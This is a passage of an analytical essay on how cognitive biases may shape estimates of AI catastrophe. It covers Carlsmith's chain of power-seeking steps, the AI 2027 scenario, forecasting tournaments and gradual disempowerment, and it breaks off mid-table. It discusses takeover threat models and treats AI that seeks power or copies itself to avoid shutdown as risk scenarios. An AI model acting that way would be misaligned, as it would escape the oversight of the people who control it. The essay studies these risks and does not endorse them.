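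The opposite error comes from leaving causes out. The classic demonstration is a 1978 experiment with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to break down the ways a system can fail. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe showing students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six branches for specific causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every hundred failures belonged to each branch.

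Some students saw a tree with three of its six branches missing. They should have moved all the missing causes to "all other problems", but moved only a small part of them. Experienced car mechanics made the same mistake.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Share under "other" in the full tree | Share that should be under "other" | Share they put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
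| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics made about 41% of the correction they should have made, compared with 16% for the students. But the mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience and still overlooked more than half of the missing share, even though it included the ignition system, which other mechanics had blamed for a quarter of all failures.

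In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This result matters more for AI because it concerns the total probability and not just how people divide it among causes. A forecaster working from an incomplete list of dangers will probably underestimate the overall risk, and adding a line for "other" won't fully correct the estimate. *Memory and Probability* suggests that this is because events grouped under "other" have little in common, so thinking of the group doesn't bring them to mind. Nobody can check a list of routes to AI catastrophe against past cases, as a mechanic can check the diagram against past repairs.

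### Longer lists that lower the estimate

Support theory predicts that listing some of an event's causes will raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged, but later experiments found that a list can also lower it. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave British and American students descriptions of people such as Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, and others how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the problems, the average judged probability was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example like tarantulas, and 44.6% with an atypical one like horses.

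Anyone who hates tarantulas or horses hates some type of pet, so the answers should have been the same. The students seem to have judged mainly the example in front of them, and found it hard to believe that Sarah hated horses. Other students studied a list of words that included the example before answering the general question, and their averages hardly changed (55.1% and 55.0%). Bringing an example to mind therefore didn't change the answers unless the example was part of the question.

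In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) likewise found that typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered the estimate. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people and found that a varied set of examples produced higher estimates than a set of similar ones. For example, a trip to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" would tend to seem more likely than one to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city".

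Detail may also make an event seem less likely because it is harder to take in. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which more detail often lowered an event's perceived likelihood, especially when people would easily have thought of the details anyway. A survey that defines AI catastrophe with a few odd or very similar examples could therefore get lower estimates than one that gives no examples. None of these experiments concerned AI, so the size of any such effect in AI surveys is unknown.

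Giving a probability for every cause of an outcome can also make the outcome seem less likely. The researchers Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported this in 2023 and called it the unlikelihood effect. In one experiment, everyone read that people had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Those who read about seven species of flea, each with a probability of around 8%, judged the infection less likely than those who read that one species was responsible. Rady News' *The more specifics people have on potential dangers the less fearful they become* (2022) reports that the effect also applies to good outcomes, such as winning something.

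Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original data and ran six new experiments. Most people who read about seven species gave answers close to 58%, but a small group gave very low answers that lowered the mean. Participants' explanations showed that some had averaged the seven probabilities instead of adding them. Those who mentioned 58% in their explanations showed no clear effect.

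Helping people with the arithmetic reduced the gap between the two versions of the flea problem. A pie chart cut it from 0.70 standard deviations to 0.23, and it disappeared when people first solved a similar problem about the share of a town's residents who owned each make of car. Help worked less well in other problems. When 21 separate causes added up to 96%, a pie chart reduced the gap only from 1.39 to 0.87. So misread numbers explain much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it.

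If a report gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance by each of eight separate routes, some readers might average these figures and think the total is about 1%. The total is 8% if only one of the routes can happen. For a chain of steps that must all happen, the probabilities multiply, so averaging them would make the outcome look much too likely.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Multiplying several fairly high probabilities gives a surprisingly low result. If an outcome requires six steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the outcome is 0.7^6, or 12%. With 80% for each step it is 26%, and with 90% it is 53%. If one person gives each step 70% and another gives each 90%, their estimates for the outcome differ by a factor of more than four.

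The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He estimated the chance that such systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone.

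| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
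| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five figures by no more than 12 points, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to double the total.

Yudkowsky argues that long chains like this make people underestimate risks, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people don't fully imagine a world where the earlier steps have happened, avoid very high probabilities even when those are correct, and forget that the outcome could happen in other ways. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. The 50%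 for the fifth stage was hard to justify, because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. But a single surprise can't show that the 2% was wrong.

An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, each step has an average chance of 45%. Multiplying those figures gives:

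0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 9%

But the steps tend to happen together, and the correct answer is:

0.5 × 0.8^3 + 0.5 × 0.1^3 ≈ 26%

Engineers have made the same mistake with safety systems. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Multiplying the five systems' individual chances of failure would have made this look almost impossible.

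The standard reply is that the multiplication is valid but the numbers being multiplied are wrong. If the first step in the invented example happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second step should rise from 45% to 72%. If the second step happens too, the chance of the third should be 79%. Multiplying 45%, 72% and 79% gives the correct total, 26%. Carlsmith defined the probability of each step as conditional on all the earlier ones, so his total follows from his estimates however many steps he uses.

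The reply is right about the mathematics, so the remaining disagreement is over whether people can estimate such conditional probabilities well. There is some reason for optimism, since Tversky and Kahneman thought it more natural to judge an effect given its cause than to judge both together. Carlsmith's 95% for the last step also shows that he was willing to use a high number. But his fifth step requires estimating how likely humanity is to lose control in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and it is hard to tell whether he or anyone else has imagined that world properly. Errors also compound, whether the estimates are too high or too low. If each of six figures is a tenth too high, their product will be 77% too high.

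Judging the whole chain at once is also unreliable, because people tend to overestimate the probability that every step will happen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe people who preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance). A reader who follows Carlsmith's argument as a story might likewise find the ending more probable than the steps allow. The most useful check would be to estimate the outcome's probability both step by step and as a whole, and to look for the reason if the two estimates differ widely.

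Carlsmith estimated the risk from one route, so his 5% leaves out people who deliberately use AI to kill, wars fought over AI, and everything after 2070. Anyone who treats it as the total risk of AI catastrophe is like the students in the fault-tree experiment who saw only half the tree. Support theory also applies within each step. Listing ways companies might make AI safe could lower the 40% estimate for the third step, and listing ways they might fail could raise it.

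### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a much more detailed account of how AI might lead to catastrophe. It describes, often month by month, a fictional American company called OpenBrain that automates its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. In one of the two endings, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of their AI systems, though only a very small group holds that control.

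The scenario was written one period at a time, by considering what would plausibly follow from each, and then the draft was thrown out and the process repeated. This is a good way to find gaps in an argument. Someone can believe in general terms that AI will soon automate research and that governments will stop anything dangerous, and notice only when writing the story month by month that the government has no time to act. Critics can also challenge the specific claims in a detailed story, and readers can compare its early chapters with events. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios could show that an outcome is feasible, help to set limits on its probability and stimulate the imagination, which could have helped the forecasters in Istanbul who hadn't thought of Poland.

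A story can't show that its ending is probable, however well it fits together. If a scenario contains twenty developments, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance that all twenty happen is only 12%. Tversky and Kahneman compared this with an attorney who fills in a missing motive, which makes the case more convincing but "can only lower probability". *AI 2027* didn't claim that everything in it would happen. Its authors have explained that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. A reader who remembers only the date could easily think they expected human-level AI by then.

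Dismissing the ending because the whole story is improbable would be just as wrong. Chinese spies' theft of an AI model is important to the plot of *AI 2027*, but AI could kill everyone without such a theft. If a thousand different stories led to disaster, each with a probability of 0.01%, the total probability could be as high as 10%, even though each story would be far-fetched.

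## Whether the biases explain experts' estimates of AI catastrophe

AI experts give human extinction from AI a much higher probability than superforecasters do, and biased imagination in either group could produce that gap. People who work on AI risk read and write many stories of disaster, which could raise their estimates. Superforecasters rely heavily on past cases, and their estimates could be too low because there are no past cases of AI catastrophe. But people also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as knowing different facts. The best evidence about this gap comes from a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and a smaller debate in 2023.

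### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. As Hadshar explains, they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both with a team over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on the long-run questions they rewarded the participants who most closely predicted each other's forecasts.

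An AI catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median answers of the superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
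| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Plain scope insensitivity can't account for the median estimates. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is 3,800 times their estimate for 2030, and both groups thought extinction by 2100 was four to six times less likely than catastrophe.

Karger and colleagues (2025) report that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The forecasts are weak evidence, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive in a few decades would make the same ones. The overestimate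 is stronger evidence, because people who mostly talk to others who agree with them would be expected to make that mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also found that people who gave a high probability to one kind of disaster strongly tended to give high probabilities to the others. The interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* gives the median estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100 as 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Karger warned in the same interview that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, so all of these numbers could be too high or too low.

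Some readers thought the participants were the problem. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next project partly to test these complaints.

### The 2023 debate

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of the 22 participants, eleven were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and others who knew AI well from their research, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy,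 the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

The debate concerned "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

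The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Little of even that small change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4. Yet when Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched what the other side had written.

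The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers suggested about 250, and the participants forecast the most promising ones. The table shows some of the results. For comparison, the two groups' median estimates of existential catastrophe at the start were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of the event | Worried group: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
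|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The US economy grows by 4% or more a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

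Learning whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown would do the most to bring the two sides together, but the effect would be small. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, under the aliases Yael and Blake. Yael put the risk at 22.9%, and would raise it to 30.5% if testers found these abilities and lower it to 19.4% if they didn't. Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap between them would therefore grow if testers found the abilities and shrink in the more likely case that they didn't. On average, it should shrink by about one percentage point, or 5% of its current size.

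Events before 2030 could explain more than 5% of the gap, because nobody asked the participants how they would respond to several of these events together. Rosenberg and colleagues also note a logical limit on how much a sceptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, since that alone would make today's estimate higher than 0.1%.

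The answers were also unstable. The organisers asked twice about two incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. The worried group's median risk estimate after such incidents was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than the estimate they had started with. Like the college graduates who gave very different answers in percentages and in the "1 in X" format, these specialists seem to have been forming some of their answers on the spot.

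Participants in each group said they would learn a lot if people like themselves changed their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all if prominent AI safety researchers became less worried. Participants probably meant that a change of mind would indicate new evidence, but they evidently trusted only their own side to recognise it.

### Rival explanations of the gap

At least five explanations could account for these results, and they make different predictions.

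| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Vivid scenarios inflate experts' estimates | Reading or picturing a vivid disaster raises an expert's estimate, mostly for AI |
| Missing precedents deflate superforecasters' estimates | Superforecasters give very low figures to anything that has never happened |
| Worried people choose to study AI risk | Experts were worried before they became experts, often about other dangers too |
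| Sceptics don't know the arguments | Sceptics become more worried as they learn them |
| The groups disagree about how fast the world changes | Their estimates get closer over longer periods |

Blake accused the worried group of something very like imaginability bias. Blake wrote that they found it far easier to envision the catastrophic ways AI might turn out than the benign ones, though the possibilities were nearly infinite, and that their forecasts showed a "bias towards catastrophe". But the sceptics could be accused of something similar, since several doubted that AI could kill people in remote places, perhaps because they couldn't picture how.

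Another participant, Teshi, noticed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps that must all happen for humanity to die out, while worried people multiply the probabilities of the steps that must all happen for it to survive. If each list has five steps and every step gets 50%, the first method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives about 97%. Breaking down only one outcome tends to make that outcome seem improbable, which could create a huge disagreement between two groups who know the same facts.

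One study has directly tested whether a vivid scenario changes experts' views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly gave them one of four short texts. One was a dramatic account of the near future from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Another was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but no text had a clear effect, and the dramatic one raised concern no more than the magazine article.

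That is weak evidence against the idea that experts are easily swayed by a good story. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. It also measured agreement with statements rather than probability estimates. And if years of reading such stories had already raised experts' estimates, one more excerpt might add nothing.

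Field favours a different explanation, that many sceptics don't know the research. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

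The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and they were both well read and worried. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part.

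The 2023 debate was a stronger test of the same idea and didn't support it. The sceptics read the arguments, questioned AI risk specialists in seminars, spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could explain the other side's case. Their median estimate of the risk rose by 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance can't explain why these eleven people dismissed the risk, though it may explain why some AI researchers do.

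Field also suggests that sceptics may be reacting to a caricature of the danger, like the one in the *Terminator* films. One respondent said the top misconception was that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". If this reaction is common among experts, fiction could lower their estimates by making the subject seem silly, whereas Yudkowsky worried only that fiction would raise them.

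Selection almost certainly plays some part, since few people would devote a career to AI safety if they thought the risk was one in a million. It also fits the correlation between threats, because a person drawn to the study of existential risk probably finds several dangers alarming. Vivid stories about AI can't explain why the experts in the tournament also gave higher estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. But the gap was much wider for AI than for the other threats, so a generally gloomy outlook can't be the whole explanation. Selection also doesn't show who is right, since people might join a field because they correctly judged it important.

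Superforecasters do not seem to neglect every risk that lacks a precedent. They thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, even though nuclear weapons have killed people in war. The sceptics in the debate did rely on history, and many started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group had its own precedents, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups reasoned from past cases but disagreed about which ones resemble AI. A bias in recall could affect which cases people choose, but no one has tested whether it does.

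### How fast, and how bad

The sceptics and the worried participants expected similar technology. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the worried participants' was 2045. The sceptics expected robots to lag behind software, companies to adopt AI slowly, and many important tasks to keep needing people.

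The groups' estimates were also closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of disasters and a longer period. The "bad outcomes" in the table include extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in people's ratings of their own lives.

| Outcome caused by AI | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
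| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups mostly disagree about when things will go wrong. The table supports this, but it also shows that they disagree about how completely things will go wrong. The worried group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 is 167 times the sceptics', while its estimate of any bad outcome by then is less than five times theirs. In percentage points, however, the gap narrows only when the period is longer. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary similarly complained that the focus on extinction was misleading. This reader mostly agreed with the worried group, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome in general.

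The tournament has the same pattern. The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio was 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100. In a survey afterwards, some participants estimated the risk assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%.

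Of the five explanations, different views about the speed of change fit these numbers best. But the biases could have shaped each side's view of speed, and the medians aren't enough to tell whether they did. Someone might expect slow change because they have studied how long electricity took to spread, or because slow change is all they remember. An expectation of fast change might come from a careful argument, or from reading many stories in which everything happens in a year.

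### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, so the forecasts' accuracy could be partly tested. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability they gave to what happened on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

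| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four results depend on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. A single surprise of this size is modest evidence that the experts understood AI better.

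Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, where the experts made larger errors. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend.

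The forecasters' error on AI doesn't look like a failure of imagination, because the Olympiad question described the event and they only had to estimate when it would happen. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030, so they could picture the event but misjudged how soon it would come. A general inability to imagine change would also have led them to underestimate green technology. Expecting little change served forecasters well on most questions, but AI was an important exception.

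This should make people trust the superforecasters' timetable for AI less, but it has a much smaller effect on their estimate of extinction. The superforecasters who answered the later survey gave a median probability of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, which rose to 1% on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. By their own reasoning, then, correcting even a completely wrong timetable would leave them well below the experts. The rest of the gap depends on whether very capable AI would turn against people, whether anyone could stop it and how hard it is to kill everyone, and test scores don't measure any of these. The lack of any clear link between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their long-run estimates supports the same conclusion.

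More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The 2026 panel

The median expert in LEAP's 2026 survey, which used the tournament's definition of catastrophe, put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. The tournament's AI experts had put it at 12% in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. Four years of unexpectedly fast progress are unlikely to have made experts less worried, so the difference is probably due to who was surveyed. LEAP includes economists and many computer scientists, while the tournament's experts included people who study existential risk for a living. This suggests that selection partly explains the high estimates, although some experts may also have changed their minds.

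LEAP's answers also support the view that speed matters. The same experts estimated a risk five times higher when they assumed rapid progress. However, the survey can't rule out that their estimates rose because the rapid scenario was more dramatic to read.

The panel's forecasts also challenge the idea that superforecasters are slow to believe in AI. The panel was asked when AI would beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares the accuracy of AI and human forecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Even the superforecasters may have been too cautious, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are already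 statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Superforecasters therefore expected faster progress than the experts did on a subject they know well, which is hard to reconcile with a general blindness to new technology.

### Does forecasting skill carry over to rare events?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions very unlike human extinction. In 2022 the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade", arguing that it used sports-like tournaments to judge extreme risks that call for other mathematical methods. They were concerned with fat-tailed processes, such as wars and pandemics, in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage. A forecaster can be right about a hundred small border clashes and still fail to predict a major war.

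Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the research was never meant to measure extreme risks. The American intelligence agencies that paid for it wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, and the organisers chose events that looked between 10% and 90% likely. That answers the accusation of pretence, but it also means that a superforecaster's 0.38% estimate for extinction lies far outside the range in which superforecasters proved their skill. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that the benefits of their methods should shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how quickly.

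It is hard to tell from outcomes which forecasters estimate rare disasters more accurately. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, and the second's imply a 90% chance. If none happens, the evidence favors the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, even though their estimates differed tenfold on a hundred questions. Human extinction from AI is a single event, so it can't provide even that much evidence.

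Tetlock and colleagues argue that the two research programmes do different jobs. Forecasters try to tell real threats from false ones, and society decides how many false alarms to accept. They estimate that, on the kind of questions used in the tournaments, catching half of all real threats would mean false alarms in roughly 16% of harmless cases for superforecasters and 31% for ordinary forecasters. Catching 99% would raise those rates to roughly 90% and 96%. These figures support their case when society can accept missing some threats, but support Taleb's when it can't accept missing any, as with extinction, because superforecasters then have almost no advantage.

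The strongest reply from Tetlock and his co-authors is that caution also depends on probabilities. Taleb and his colleagues accept that some warnings are frivolous, and Tetlock's group asks how anyone could identify those without judging how likely each disaster is. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Someone who wants to halt AI development because the worst case is extinction still has to explain why AI should be stopped and the collider shouldn't, and the explanation will almost certainly include a claim about probability. Taleb's criticism is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it applies equally to the 3% given by the experts, who have no record of accuracy on rare events either.

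One sceptic in the 2023 debate wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". With today's population, the expected deaths are about 49 million and 1.2 billion. Treating the two risks alike makes sense if a 1% risk already justifies everything a government could do. If a 25% risk would justify more, such as banning advanced AI altogether, the sceptic was making a mistake much like scope insensitivity, but with probabilities instead of deaths.

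## Which kinds of AI catastrophe experts attend to

A single estimate of the risk from AI covers several very different events. If experts judge these events by how easily they can picture them, they should worry too much about a machine uprising and too little about disasters that have no villain and no obvious beginning. The main candidates are:

- A sudden takeover, in which AI systems that people can't control seize power, perhaps within days or months.
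- Deliberate misuse, in which people use AI to do enormous harm, for example by designing a biological weapon.
- War, which AI could start, escalate or make far deadlier.
- A gradual loss of human influence, in which people hand over work and decisions until they can no longer steer their own societies, although no AI ever attacks them.

A takeover, an engineered plague or a war would make a good film. A gradual loss of human influence is harder to imagine as a film, because it would not happen on any particular day.

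### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

Writers on existential risk have mostly described catastrophes with a clear turning point. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls these decisive and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually treat these harms as matters of ethics or social policy, and none of them on its own looks like a threat to humanity's existence.

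If a society can survive any shock up to a certain size, and each new disruption lowers that limit by 10%, then ten disruptions reduce it to 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its original level. An epidemic half as bad as the worst one the society could once have survived would now destroy it. Someone who judged each disruption separately would have found all ten tolerable, and a historian might attribute the collapse to the epidemic rather than to the disruptions.

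*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path through the economy. AI becomes capable, companies adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. No single AI system is responsible, so making each system safer would not be enough. Much of the work of prevention would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

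In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed human labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI can do what people do, institutions will need people less and these checks will weaken. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without hostile AI or any single dramatic advance in AI capabilities.

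*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and this one, and points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption needs defending, because people losing their jobs could vote to slow AI down while their votes still count. A defender could reply that any country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. But then the scenario also requires that countries fail to cooperate, and each extra condition makes it less probable.

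Several of the best-known forecasts leave out catastrophes in which people remain rich and healthy but permanently lose all say over their future. The 2022 tournament, the 2023 debate and the LEAP panel all defined catastrophe by mass death or a collapse of the population or the economy. A forecaster could therefore think such an outcome very likely and still give a low probability of catastrophe.

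### The 2026 Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

The researchers invited 826 people, who were either in a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals or nominated by colleagues taking part in the survey. Of these, 163 completed it. The other 40% or so of the panel seems to have come through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Every panellist needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes,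 professors and government policymakers among them. Only nine panellists gave a frontier AI company as their employer.

The 24 categories came from an MIT database that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

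For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Measured in deaths, "negligible" and "minor" meant none, "substantial" meant up to 99, "severe" meant up to a million, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million. The scale also defined these levels for nine other kinds of harm, including financial loss and damage to democracy. Experts divided the points once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

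The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by misaligned AI, which wasn't among them.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
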